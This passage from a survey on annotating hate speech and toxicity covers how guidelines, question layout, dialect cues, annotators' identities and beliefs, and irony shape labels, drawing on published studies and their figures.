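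The rows for Fleiss' kappa and Randolph's kappa are almost certainly swapped. With two labels, Randolph's kappa sets chance agreement at 50%, so it should be (0.768 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.54 for the yes-or-no group and (0.846 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.69 for the other. Fleiss' formula never puts chance agreement below 50% when there are two labels, so Fleiss' kappa can't be the higher of the two. Fleiss' kappa therefore probably rose from 0.48 to 0.58, a smaller gain than reported.

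The gain is uncertain because each of the 15 comments makes up almost 7% of the test, and the researchers report no significance test. Part of the gain may come from the fixed rule for combining the answers, which meant that annotators no longer had to decide where to set the threshold. Participants agreed fairly well on a comment's attitude and target but much less on how it expressed the attitude. Some admitted that they were tempted to call a comment negative just because they disagreed with it.

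Splitting a label into smaller questions doesn't guarantee high agreement. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), six annotators each answered two questions about 200 TikTok items, and the researchers derived an anti-immigrant label from the answers. Alpha was 0.57 for one question, 0.49 for the other and 0.49 for the derived label. One annotator's answers led to the anti-immigrant label for 34–37% of items, compared with 16–29% for the others, so annotators still applied different thresholds when they answered the smaller questions.

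Labels can also change when researchers derive them from annotators' answers about a comment's features instead of asking whether the comment breaks a rule. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented a rule for an online forum that barred comments with any of three features, such as obscene language. One group of crowdworkers said whether each feature was present, without seeing the rule. If a person found at least one feature, the researchers counted that as a judgment that the comment broke the rule. Another group saw the rule and said whether the comment broke it. Twenty people in each group judged each of 2,000 comments.

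The derived labels contained more violations, although the two methods should logically give the same result. The average gap for comments was under eight percentage points, and Balagopalan and colleagues found a statistically significant difference for 3.5% of individual comments. The gap was 15 to 20 points in parallel experiments with pictures of school meals and dogs. Telling people that the question was whether a comment was "respectful" did not remove the difference. People seem to give others the benefit of the doubt when their answer amounts to an accusation.

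Balagopalan and colleagues found that language models trained on the derived labels also wrongly predicted violations more often than models trained on direct judgements. Switching to direct judgements improved a small model's accuracy by about 5.5%, compared with 2.1% from switching to a bigger model.

If a platform wants software to make the same decisions as its moderators, this is a reason to ask annotators directly whether a post breaks the rule. The smaller questions are better for a researcher who wants to know which part of a definition annotators dispute. A team that asks both can also measure how often its checklist labels a post as a violation when its annotators would not.

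### Telling annotators about dialect and race

Instructions can also change labels by telling annotators something about a text's author. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, suspected that annotators were mistaking African American English for abuse. Using software that estimates a tweet's dialect from its words, they found that tweets with more signs of African American English were more likely to be labelled "offensive" in the Davidson corpus (a correlation of 0.42) and "abusive" in the dataset by Founta and colleagues (0.35). A classifier trained on the Davidson corpus labelled 46% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English.

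The team then ran an experiment with 1,351 tweets from the two datasets. Crowdworkers said whether each tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone, answering "no", "maybe" or "yes". A control group of 110 workers saw only the tweet. Another 143 saw its estimated dialect, and 81 saw the likely race of its author. Each tweet received five answers in each condition. These are the results for tweets in African American English, with averages that count "maybe" as a half:

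| | Tweet only | With dialect | With likely race |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes", offensive to someone | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Average, offensive to someone | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| "Yes", offensive to me | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |
| Average, offensive to me | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Both kinds of information made workers significantly less likely to say that a text could offend others. Only the information about race significantly changed their answers about whether it offended them personally. A perspectivist would want to record those personal reactions, but this result suggests that workers' answers about them depend partly on what the researcher chooses to mention.

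Along with the label, workers read instructions explaining that certain words are less toxic when a member of a minority uses them, and that some are harmless in African American English. The instructions included worked examples, among them a Black author's joke about losing a basketball game that the researchers had marked as not toxic. Because the experiment tested this short lesson in interpretation together with a reminder about race, it can't show which of them changed the answers.

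The experiment also can't show that the new labels are more accurate. Sap and colleagues assume that tweets in one dialect are no more toxic on average than those in another, a reasonable assumption that they did not test. About three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have avoided the word "offensive" for fear of seeming prejudiced. Software guessed each tweeter's race, and workers who trusted the guess too much could have excused real abuse, for example of women. Even so, the instructions corrected a specific and likely error, since a reader who doesn't know a dialect can easily mistake a friendly expression for an insult.

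Whether to give such a lesson depends on the dataset's purpose. Khurana and colleagues think that people building a dataset to train or test a system should make annotators aware of their biases, even when they want several perspectives. A researcher who wants to measure those biases should influence annotators as little as possible.

### Question order and screen layout

Two teams could use identical definitions and still get different labels because they arranged the questions differently. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) took 3,000 tweets from the Davidson corpus and discarded the old labels. They recruited 917 Americans through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants, and randomly assigned each to one of five versions of the task. Everyone read the same tutorial, with definitions and examples of hate speech and offensive language, and labelled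 up to 50 tweets. Three annotators labelled each tweet in each version, and they could label a tweet as both hateful and offensive.

| Version | Layout | Hate speech | Offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Both labels and "neither" on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| B | Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| C | Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| D | All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
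| E | All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

The estimated share of hate speech in the sample was a quarter higher with version D than with version A. Version A, probably the most common design because it needs the fewest clicks, gave the lowest shares for both labels. Annotators may have ticked one box and moved on, whereas a separate screen forces them to consider each question. Kern and colleagues suggest that fatigue explains some of the remaining difference. Annotators who went through the whole batch twice used the second label less often than annotators who began with that label.

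The direction of such effects is hard to predict. In *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights*, Eckman, Beck and colleagues (2022) presented a forerunner of this study, in which 1,007 annotators labeled 20 tweets from the same corpus. Kern and colleagues report that these annotators found 41.3% of tweets hateful and 40.0% offensive when both questions were on one screen, 46.6% and 35.4% when the hate speech question came first, and 39.3% and 33.8% when it came second. The single screen produced the highest share of offensive tweets in the forerunner but the lowest in the larger study. The answer format or the small number of tweets may explain the reversal, but dataset builders can't apply a standard correction for using one screen.

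Kern and colleagues also compared the majority labels from each pair of versions. Alpha ranged from 0.63 to 0.74 for offensive language and from 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech. These figures exaggerate the effect of layout because different people labelled each version. Two groups using the same version would also have disagreed, and the researchers did not run any version twice to measure how much.

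To see whether the differences affect classifiers, the team trained BERT models on the labels from each version and tested them on 750 other tweets from the sample, which had labels from all five versions. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on tweets with a label and the accuracy on tweets without it. It ranged from 0.77 to 0.80 for offensive language, with version A lowest, and from 0.68 to 0.70 for hate speech, with version C lowest. Alpha between the models' predictions ranged from 0.68 to 0.90 for offensive language and from 0.75 to 0.84 for hate speech. The layout therefore had a modest effect on the models' accuracy and a larger effect on which tweets they flagged.

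Models trained on labels from one version of the task did no better on test labels from that version than on labels from the others. They should have done better if they had learned a different version of hate speech from each layout, so much of the difference between versions may be noise or a general shift in how often people say yes. That would be reassuring for someone ranking tweets but not for someone estimating how many are hateful. Dataset builders rarely document the layout, and Kern and colleagues recommend that they do. The same care may be needed when language models do the labeling. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) tested seven models on 12 versions of the task with the same 3,000 tweets.

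### What higher agreement does not show

Annotators can agree almost perfectly while following a bad rule. If guidelines told them to label a post hateful if and only if it contained a word from a list, kappa would be close to 1. Annotators would label as hateful the friendly uses of slurs that Sap and colleagues' instructions asked workers to recognise, and they would never label "the refugees will live off our money" as hateful. Detailed guidelines for real projects are far more careful, but every ruling that replaces a judgement with something easier to spot brings them a little closer to such a rule.

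High agreement within a team also doesn't show that another team means the same thing by a label. In *Explain the Flag*, the French annotators reached an alpha of 0.74 under the new definition, the highest of the three languages, but their labels matched the original ones especially poorly. Similarly, Röttger and colleagues' kappa of 0.78 shows that annotators can apply their guidelines consistently, but not that the resulting labels are desirable. Nobody recorded how often the rules led annotators to choose a label they thought was wrong, so the annotators' own judgments may still differ.

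If annotators agree because a rule in the guidelines covers the post, agreement should fall when posts contain new slang or concern a new target. But researchers usually measure agreement on posts much like the ones they wrote the guidelines for.

### An experiment that would settle it

The existing experiments each change several things at once or leave out a comparison. One larger experiment could deal with most of the gaps. Researchers would write four sets of instructions:

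- a short definition;
- a longer explanation of the same definition, without rulings on hard cases;
- the definition with detailed rulings on hard cases;
- equally detailed rulings that draw the boundary elsewhere, for example by counting professions and political parties as protected groups.

They would give each of the four sets of instructions to two groups of 20 annotators and tell only one of the two groups to set their own feelings aside. Each of the 160 annotators would label 200 posts that nobody had used in writing the instructions, half of which had divided earlier annotators. A week later, each would label 20 of the posts again and give a personal opinion on 50. The repeated labels would show how much of the disagreement comes from annotators being inconsistent with themselves, which Abercrombie and colleagues measured in the same way in *Consistency is Key* (2023). Wessel and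 colleagues name the lack of repeated ratings as a limit of their own design.

The whole experiment would need 43,200 answers, slightly fewer than Kern and colleagues collected. At 20 seconds per answer and £16 an hour, annotators' pay would come to about £3,800.

Supporters of prescriptive annotation would be right about what guidelines can do if agreement rose sharply in the groups given rulings, whether or not they were also told to be objective, and stayed high on the unfamiliar posts. If agreement rose equally under both sets of rulings but the labels diverged, choosing between the sets would be a policy question that agreement scores could not settle. Perspectivists would have the stronger argument if annotators given rulings still disagreed on the unfamiliar posts but each gave the same answers a week later, because neither carelessness nor missing instructions would explain the disagreement.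 Comparing the labels with annotators' personal opinions would show how often, and on which posts, the rules had overridden their beliefs.

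## How far labels depend on who the annotators are

Detailed guidelines can bring strangers' labels close together, but dataset builders still have to choose the annotators. They could hire activists, members of the groups that abusers target, a cross-section of a platform's users, or whoever costs least. The cheapest annotators would be good enough if every group gave the same labels. Some researchers think the groups differ so much that only specialists or targeted people should decide what counts as abuse. Others have found that annotators' age, race or gender does little to predict their labels.

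### Experts and members of targeted groups

Some argue for using specialists as annotators because recognising abuse takes knowledge of coded insults and of how a community talks. Activists learn this through their work, and members of a targeted group often learn it from insults they have received.

Waseem (2016) compared labels from feminist and anti-racist activists with labels from crowd workers, and found that the crowd workers labelled more of the texts as racist or sexist. Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, treat the extra labels as mistakes. They may well be right, since people who know little about racism may go by slurs and swear words, as some workers apparently did with the Davidson corpus. But this assumes that the activists' labels were correct, which the comparison can't show. Activists may instead see so much extreme abuse that they no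 longer notice milder kinds.

Experts can also have blind spots. Goyal and colleagues cite a later study by Davidson's team, in which a classifier trained on experts' labels flagged tweets as sexist nearly twice as often when they were in a style associated with Black Americans as when they were in a white-aligned style.

People who know a place and its politics may be easier to hire than experts on hate speech. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023) describes a project whose annotators understood Myanmar's society and politics but were not necessarily hate speech experts. Pairs of annotators labelled the same 100 posts a day for four days and gave each other feedback. Average agreement, not corrected for chance, rose from 68.75% to 93%, so local knowledge alone evidently wasn't enough to produce consistent labels.

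Goyal and colleagues tested whether raters who belong to a targeted group label comments differently. A recruitment company put together three pools of Americans aged 18 to 35: people who identified as African American, people who identified as LGBTQ, and a control pool who identified as neither. Five raters from each pool judged each of 25,500 comments from news sites. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people, and the rest mentioned neither.

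The table gives the control pool's odds of using each label, divided by the other pool's odds. The odds are the number of people who chose a label divided by the number who didn't, so a figure below 1 means the control pool used the label less.

| Label | Control against LGBTQ pool | Control against African American pool |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 0.957 | 0.986 (not significant) |
| Identity attack | 0.905 | 0.942 |
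| Insult | 0.930 | 1.066 |
| Profanity | 0.957 | 0.954 |
| Threat | 0.820 | 0.714 |

With 382,500 ratings, even tiny gaps are statistically significant, and most of these gaps are tiny. If half of the LGBTQ pool called a comment toxic, a ratio of 0.957 would mean that about 49% of the control pool did too. The gap for threats is larger in relative terms, but raters rarely used that label. If African American raters labeled 1% of comments as threats, the control pool would label about 0.7% that way.

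The pools differed more on single comments than in these averages. On about 12% of comments, a specialised pool's average toxicity rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale. The differences ran in both directions, so they largely cancelled out in the averages. Where the African American and control pools differed this much, the control pool called more of the comments toxic (7.2%, compared with 4.5%). Comments that mentioned one of the groups made up 71% of the strongly disputed ones, but they also made up two thirds of the whole sample. Two pools of five people from the same background would also differ on some comments, so identity can't account for the whole 12%.

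Every rater had also passed a test of 50 sample comments, which explained the right answer after each mistake, and all of them used the same definition of toxicity. This probably narrowed the differences between pools. A company that trains its annotators the same way should expect small differences too, but the experiment is a poor guide to how untrained people react.

### Beliefs and experience

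Annotators of the same race or gender can hold very different views about racism and free speech. For *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans, 85% of them white and 13% Black, to rate the same 15 posts for how offensive and how racist each was, and then to answer questions about these views. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English, and five contained swear words that didn't refer to any group.

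For the five prejudiced posts, these traits went with people's average ratings of offensiveness:

| Trait of the annotator | Correlation with rating the posts offensive | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs, such as denying that racial inequality exists | −0.51 | 26% |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.45 | 20% |
| Belief that offensive speech should be free | −0.39 | 16% |
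| Conservative politics | −0.37 | 14% |
| Being a woman, not a man | about 0.16 | 2.5% |
| Being Black, not white | about 0.10 | 1% |

The share explained is the square of the correlation. The shares overlap, so adding them would count some of the variation twice. The correlations in the last two rows are converted from differences between group averages. On average, Black participants rated the posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness and white participants 3.59, so both groups found them very offensive.

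Beliefs mattered far more than race or gender, partly because the questions about beliefs were close to the rating task. If someone thinks racism hardly exists any more, it is fairly easy to predict how they will rate a post about white pride. Participants also answered these questions after rating the posts, so some may have adjusted their stated beliefs to fit their ratings.

In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts from existing datasets. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black participants rated each post. People with more racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less offensive, but the association was much weaker (a coefficient of −0.13). The comparison with the first study is rough, because the two figures were calculated differently and the second study asked only one question per belief. However, a person's average over several posts is more stable than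 a single rating, and dataset builders need the single ratings.

In the second study, conservative raters found posts in African American English more offensive and more racist than liberal raters did, the reverse of the pattern for anti-Black posts. Black and white participants in the first study did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the dialect. Dataset builders who want to avoid the dialect bias in the Davidson corpus therefore can't rely on Black annotators alone. Sap and colleagues suggest recruiting people who speak the dialect or know that its features aren't offensive in themselves.

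Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, looked at experience as well as identity. They had 17,280 Americans rate the toxicity of comments from Twitter, Reddit and the forum 4chan. Each person rated 20 comments, and five people rated each comment. Participants disagreed to some degree on 85% of the 107,620 comments, though the researchers had deliberately oversampled the kinds of comments that divided people in a pilot. Participants were paid one dollar for a task that took a median of 13 minutes, so haste probably added to the disagreement.

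With other traits held constant, the odds of calling a comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ participants as for others. They were also higher for people who had experienced harassment. For people who regularly saw others being harassed, the odds were 0.78 times those of everyone else, perhaps because they had become used to it. No single trait determined how someone rated the comments.

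Kumar and colleagues then adjusted the score at which Google's Perspective API counts a comment as toxic. Accuracy improved by 22% with a separate threshold for each demographic group and by 86% with one for each person.

Other studies have found more annotator traits associated with labelling decisions. Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, linked age and personality to the judgements of 170 annotators, though each annotator saw only one hateful and one neutral post. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) reports that novice annotators who saw a group as competent were more sensitive to hate speech against it and disagreed less about it. Researchers will probably find more such traits, and no project can recruit annotators to cover them all.

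### Annotators from different countries

People who share a language may not share the background needed to understand a post. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, collected 1,580 posts, including some from Australia, Britain, Singapore and South Africa. Five people from each of those countries and five from the United States labelled every post as hateful or not, and the majority vote among each country's annotators decided that country's label. The labels from all five countries matched on 56.2% of the posts.

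One Australian post used a derogatory short form of "Aboriginal". Most annotators in each of Australia, Britain and South Africa called it hate speech, but most in the United States and in Singapore didn't. On average, two countries agreed on 76% of the posts collected from four of these countries and on 80% of the posts from an existing, mostly American dataset.

Any two groups of five people will sometimes reach different majorities, so Lee and colleagues measured how often this would happen regardless of nationality. For each post, they drew two groups of five at random from the 25 annotators, compared the majority labels, and repeated this 100,000 times. On average, the random groups agreed on 81% of posts and pairs of countries agreed on 78.8%.

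Nationality mattered more for some pairs of countries than for others. Annotators from Australia and Britain agreed on 83.7% of posts, more than random groups did, while those from Singapore and South Africa agreed on only 74%, far less than would be expected of random groups. But the researchers recruited annotators in Singapore through a different company from the one they used in the other three countries, so part of the gap may come from who signs up to each service. When they examined 400 of the disputed posts, the most common explanations for the disagreement were sarcasm that people read differently and personal bias on divisive topics.

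### From groups to individuals

A difference between groups can be real and still be almost useless for predicting what one person will do. Suppose 1,000 LGBTQ people and 1,000 others judge the same comment, and the odds differ by the 1.64 that Kumar and colleagues found:

| | Toxic | Not toxic | Best guess for each person | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGBTQ participants | 410 | 590 | Not toxic | 590 |
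| Other participants | 300 | 700 | Not toxic | 700 |

Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in a million times. But knowing a person's group would not help to guess their answer. Most people in each group said "not toxic", so that is the best guess for everyone, and it is correct for 1,290 of the 2,000 people.

Knowing an annotator's group helps predict their label only when the majority in one group chooses a different label from the majority in the other. At the same odds ratio, it helps most with a comment that about 56% of one group and 44% of the other call toxic. Guessing by group is then right 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing without it.

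The gap can still affect a dataset's labels a good deal, even when nobody could guess an individual annotator's answer. If five LGBTQ annotators judge the comment in the table, the chance that at least three call it toxic is about 33%. For five of the other participants it is about 16%. Under a majority vote, a difference of 11 percentage points therefore makes a "toxic" label about twice as likely.

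Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether demographic groups help predict individual annotators' labels, using 5,002 of Kumar and colleagues' participants. The ecological fallacy is inferring what an individual does from how a group behaves on average. The researchers started with the usual model for predicting each annotator's labels, which has a part shared by all annotators followed by separate layers for each one. Between these they added a layer for each demographic group, so that all women, for example, shared one. As a control, they built the same model but assigned people to groups at random.

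The real groups made no significant difference for gender, age, education or sexual orientation. Predictions for men had an F1 of 68.0 without group layers, 67.7 with real groups and 67.6 with random ones. For women, all three figures were between 62.2 and 62.4. Orlikowski and colleagues caution that the model already had about 20 labels from each person and may have learned from them what the group would have added. The data also covers all kinds of toxicity, and group differences may be larger for comments about the groups themselves.

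Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, reached the opposite conclusion using data from the same source. They gave their model each annotator's combination of traits, including education, politics, age, gender, race, sexuality, income and the importance of religion. They also dropped the separate layers, arguing that 20 labels are too few to train one. F1 for predicting individual labels rose from 0.543 with separate layers to 0.645 with combined traits, and from 0.608 to 0.725 on a hate speech dataset.

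The combination of traits may partly serve to identify individual annotators. Eight traits with only three possible values each would make 6,561 combinations, more than the number of annotators in the toxicity data, so many people probably had a combination to themselves. In the hate speech data, nearly everyone in the test set had also contributed labels to the training set. A model could then learn that one particular 40-year-old graduate is strict without learning anything about graduates or 40-year-olds in general. The gain is useful to a platform that wants to predict its existing annotators' labels, but only a test on new people could show that the traits themselves help predict labels. The same test would matter to anyone hoping to have a language model answer on behalf of a demographic group.

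In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) ask which annotator traits still matter after allowing for each annotator's habits. A strict person who labels 20 comments supplies 20 strict labels, and an analysis that treats them as independent will find patterns too easily. Maurer and colleagues point out that Kumar and colleagues did not allow for this. For their own analysis of four datasets, they used a statistical model that gave every annotator and every text its own baseline and shrank weak effects towards zero.

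In two of the datasets, no annotator trait remained a predictor of the labels on its own. A third dataset has annotators from several countries, who were split at random into two halves. The only single trait that predicted labels in both halves was how much people cared about protecting the vulnerable. In three separate subsets of Kumar and colleagues' data, the only traits that predicted labels in all three were views about the comment itself: whether the annotator minded seeing it and whether it should come down. Those answers explain little, because they come from the same judgement as the answer to "is this toxic?"

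Annotators' traits did matter for some kinds of text. In one dataset, hateful words raised older annotators' ratings more than younger ones'. In another, women seemed to give higher toxicity ratings to posts containing slurs about prostitution. These results fit the idea that groups differ mostly on posts about them, and that the differences shrink when researchers average over all posts. Maurer and colleagues concede that their method is conservative, and that splitting Kumar and colleagues' data may have hidden effects that the full dataset would have shown.

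### Disagreement within a community

Members of a group may disagree even about posts that concern the group. Many communities have reclaimed slurs, using among themselves words that outsiders use against them, and the case for annotators from the community looks strongest for posts containing these words. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, recruited 21 people through networks for Black people, LGBTQ people and women in AI research. Each judged 100 posts containing a slur against a group they belonged to, and said whether a moderation system should report the post as hate speech, once assuming the author belonged to the group and once assuming the author didn't.

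Average alpha across the questions was 0.15 for the anti-gay slur, 0.06 for the anti-Black slur and 0.21 for the slur against women. Annotators agreed most on whether a post was derogatory, but alpha for that question was still only 0.19 to 0.33. The answer often depended on whether the author belonged to the group the slur targets. Annotators can't tell this from the post alone, and they may have had different authors in mind. One annotator thought a tweet about a "lemonade moment" referred to Beyoncé, while a researcher who discussed it with her thought it was nonsense.

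The sample is tiny, and Chance and colleagues don't claim that it represents any community. They also gave annotators no training because they believed these people already understood the task. Anyone who favours written guidelines could attribute the low scores to the lack of training. No outsiders labelled the posts, so the results can't show whether outsiders would have done worse. But the results do make it hard to defend hiring two or three members of a group and treating their majority label as the group's view.

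### The same annotator two weeks later

All these comparisons assume that an annotator would label the same post the same way again. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie and colleagues had sixteen American crowd workers label 50 posts twice, two weeks apart. The posts came from an offensive language dataset and were chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed on them. The workers gave the same answer 74.4% of the time. An earlier study of hate speech by Abercrombie and other researchers, also with a gap of about two weeks, found 74.5%.

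On the same posts, any two workers agreed 68.3% of the time. Two people with identical views who wavered as much as these workers did would also agree about 74% of the time, because each would be as likely to differ from the other as from their own earlier answer. Wavering alone could therefore account for most of the disagreement between the workers. The posts were unusually difficult, which limits how far this applies. Bazaid and Zubiaga's annotators, who saw a broader mix of comments, changed only about 7% of their labels.

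Abercrombie and colleagues cite two studies of other language tasks in which people became less consistent with their own earlier answers as the time between readings grew. Annotators who see a post again within the same session may simply remember their answer.

*An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) explains why repeated labels are especially useful for a subjective task. People can reasonably disagree about the best flavour of ice cream, but each of them should name the same flavour next week. Abercrombie and colleagues turned this idea into a grid, which can place a text according to both kinds of agreement. The percentages are the shares of the 50 offensive language posts that fell into each cell:

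| | Annotators repeat their own labels | Annotators change their own labels |
|---|---|---|
| They agree with one another | Straightforward (38%) | Systematic error, or changing values (14%) |
| They disagree with one another | Differing perspectives (18%) | Ambiguous text or poor labelling (30%) |

Perspectivists would want to keep the disagreement in the lower left cell, which held nine of the 50 posts. The grid is still unproven, though. Two researchers sorted the posts into straightforward, ambiguous and subjective, but they agreed poorly with each other (kappa 0.26), and across the study's four language tasks their categories did not match the grid. Few teams collect the data the grid needs. Abercrombie and colleagues searched more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that reported whether annotators agreed with themselves. One of the 56 was about abusive language.

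### Recruiting a pool

For a dataset that applies a written policy, the evidence favours choosing annotators for how well they understand the posts. A builder can test this directly by asking candidates to explain sample posts with the slang, dialect and local references that the dataset will contain. Group membership is a rougher guide, because some African American annotators will not know the slang of another generation and some outsiders will. People who have been targets of abuse are still worth recruiting, because while the guidelines are in draft they can point out missing rules that outsiders may not know to ask about.

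A dataset meant to record opinions needs a defined population, and the mix of annotators has to be right for each post as well as for the whole dataset. Goyal and colleagues put African Americans at 13.4% of the US population and LGBTQ people at 4.5%. If each post went to five Americans chosen at random, about half of the posts would have no African American annotator and about four fifths would have no LGBTQ annotator. African Americans would be in the majority on about 2% of posts, so even if the pool matched the census, a majority vote would rarely reflect either group's view when the other annotators disagreed with it.

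Dataset builders can send posts about a group to more of its members and keep their answers separate from everyone else's. Balancing the pool of annotators by politics is probably at least as important as balancing it by gender, given how much beliefs mattered in Sap and colleagues' studies. In a small pool, it may be more realistic to ask annotators a few questions about their attitudes and record the answers than to fill a quota for every trait. Either way, each annotator should see some of the same posts again a couple of weeks later.

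Much of the remaining dispute is about why groups differ. The guideline experiment proposed earlier could address this with a few changes. Half of the annotators in each condition would belong to a group that many of the posts target. Two pools from the same background would also label the posts, to show how much pools differ even when their backgrounds match. After the first round, researchers would explain the slang or stereotype in each disputed post and let everyone label it again.

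If outsiders moved towards the targeted group's labels after an explanation, the gap came from a lack of knowledge, and builders could close it through training. If outsiders understood the explanation but kept their answers, the gap would come from different values, and someone would have to decide whose values the dataset should follow. If the gap was no wider than the one between two similar pools of annotators, or if detailed rulings closed it, builders could stop recruiting by identity for work that applies a fixed policy. Researchers could also settle Zhang and Çöltekin's disagreement with Orlikowski and colleagues by checking whether annotators' traits help a model predict the labels of people who were not in its training data.

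## Labelling irony

Annotators can know all the slang in a post and still disagree about whether the writer meant it. Lee and colleagues found that sarcasm was one of the most common explanations for disagreements between annotators from different countries. Irony is language whose intended meaning differs from its literal meaning and often reverses it. Many people use "sarcasm" for its sharper forms, but experts disagree on the boundary between the two, and dataset builders often treat them alike.

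Annotators who miss a writer's irony can make two opposite errors. They may label a post abusive when the writer repeats a bigoted remark to mock it, or harmless when the writer disguises contempt as praise.

Vidgen and Derczynski cite studies that found irony in 11% of hateful Italian tweets, 33.9% of deleted comments in a Croatian dataset and 18.1% of those in a Slovene one. The figures for deleted comments don't show that irony makes deletion more likely, because that would require comparing them with the share of irony among comments that stayed up. Vidgen and Derczynski also report that irony is one of the most common reasons why moderators have to reconsider a comment after an appeal. They advise dataset builders to at least take a position on irony in their guidelines, since annotators who rely on their own judgement will handle it inconsistently.

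### Three possible rules

Dataset builders can tell annotators to label the literal words, the author's meaning or the reader's impression. These can differ when a post is ironic, as in the invented example "Oh good, a woman is parking the van. What could possibly go wrong?"

| Rule | Question for the annotator | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Literal words | Do the words themselves insult anyone? | Not abusive, because the writer claims to be pleased |
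| Author's meaning | What did the writer want to say, and is that abusive? | Abusive if the writer thinks women park badly, but not if she is the driver and is mocking colleagues who think so |
| Reader's impression | Does the post seem abusive to you? | If three of five annotators say yes, the majority label is "abusive" and the soft label is 60% |

The literal rule is the easiest to apply consistently, but it misses disguised insults. It also labels mockery of bigots as abusive. If someone writes "Of course women can't park. My mother has only driven a bus for thirty years", the first sentence is an insult when taken literally.

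The second rule suits a platform that wants to remove disguised abuse and leave satire alone, but annotators usually have to guess what the author meant. Under the third rule, annotators report only their own reaction, which they know. The label then depends on who read the post, which perspectivists accept but a platform enforcing one policy may not.

Researchers distinguish intended irony, which the author says they meant, from perceived irony, which a reader sees. Oprea and Magdy (2019), in *Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm*, suggest that intended irony matters for opinion-tracking software and perceived irony for hate speech detection. Using perceived irony to detect hate speech makes sense if the purpose is to protect readers, but it fits less well with definitions of hate speech that depend on the writer's intent, such as the one behind the Davidson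 corpus.

### What existing irony guidelines ask for

Van Hee, Lefever and Hoste (2016), in *Guidelines for Annotating Irony in Social Media Text*, define irony as a clash between two evaluations. The writer expresses a positive opinion and means a negative one, or the reverse. In "Exams start tomorrow. Yay, can't wait!" the cheerful words clash with what most people think of exams. Annotators choose one of three labels:

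- ironic by means of a clash;
- another type of irony, such as a no-smoking sign in the lobby of a tobacco company;
- not ironic.

Annotators also record how confident they are. If they find a clash, they say whether the irony is harsh, meaning that it ridicules or hurts someone. For example, a sarcastic compliment on a person's communication skills is harsh, but a joke about tomorrow's exam is not. Someone building an abuse dataset could use the harshness label directly, because it separates irony with a victim from irony without one.

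Van Hee and colleagues collected their tweets by searching for the hashtags #sarcasm, #irony and #not, so annotators could often see that the tweet's writer had marked it as ironic. Annotators tick a box when a tweet can't be understood as ironic without the hashtag. For example, "My little brother is absolutely awesome! #not" would read as ordinary affection without "#not". If a tweet gives too little context to understand the irony, they label it "not ironic". This default keeps annotators from guessing, but in a collection of posts without hashtags it would cause many ironic posts to be labelled as sincere.

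*MultiPICo* (Casola, Frenda and colleagues, 2024) gave annotators much shorter instructions. These defined irony as a device that intentionally conveys the opposite of the literal meaning, included one ironic and one sincere reply to the same message, and told annotators to mark irony "as you perceive it". The definition refers to the author's intention, but annotators report their own impressions. An annotator who found a reply funny but doubted that the author meant it that way could reasonably choose either answer.

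*Guidelines for the Annotation of Irony*, by Bosco, Anselma and colleagues in Turin, lists seven rhetorical figures that can make a reply ironic, including exaggeration, euphemism and rhetorical questions, plus a category for everything else. Annotators see only replies that already count as ironic and name the figures that trigger the irony. In *Towards a Perspectivist Understanding of Irony through Rhetorical Figures*, Balestrucci, Oliverio and colleagues (2025) had six people with a strong background in linguistics apply the same categories to 200 Italian replies. Even with detailed guidelines, their average kappa was only 0.198. Agreement was highest for rhetorical questions (0.426), which usually end in a question mark, and lowest for oxymorons (0.084). Some scores may be low because the figure was rare, but the result suggests that a list of rhetorical figures isn't enough to make annotators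 agree about irony.

### Authors against readers

To find out how often readers recognise intended sarcasm, researchers need to ask writers whether they meant to be sarcastic. For *iSarcasm*, Oprea and Magdy (2020) asked Twitter users for links to one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets they had posted. Each user explained why the sarcastic tweet was sarcastic and rewrote it to say the same thing plainly. One had called staring into the fridge without choosing anything "a cool way to diet", and explained that the tweet was really about indecision. A linguist removed tweets whose explanations were unclear. The final dataset has 777 sarcastic tweets and 3,707 non-sarcastic ones.

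For the test part of the dataset, three outside annotators labelled each tweet, and the majority decided. The team chose annotators of the same gender and country to reduce cultural differences. These are the results:

| | Readers: sarcastic | Readers: not sarcastic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author: sarcastic | 61 | 26 | 87 |
| Author: not sarcastic | 50 | 322 | 372 |
| Total | 111 | 348 | 459 |

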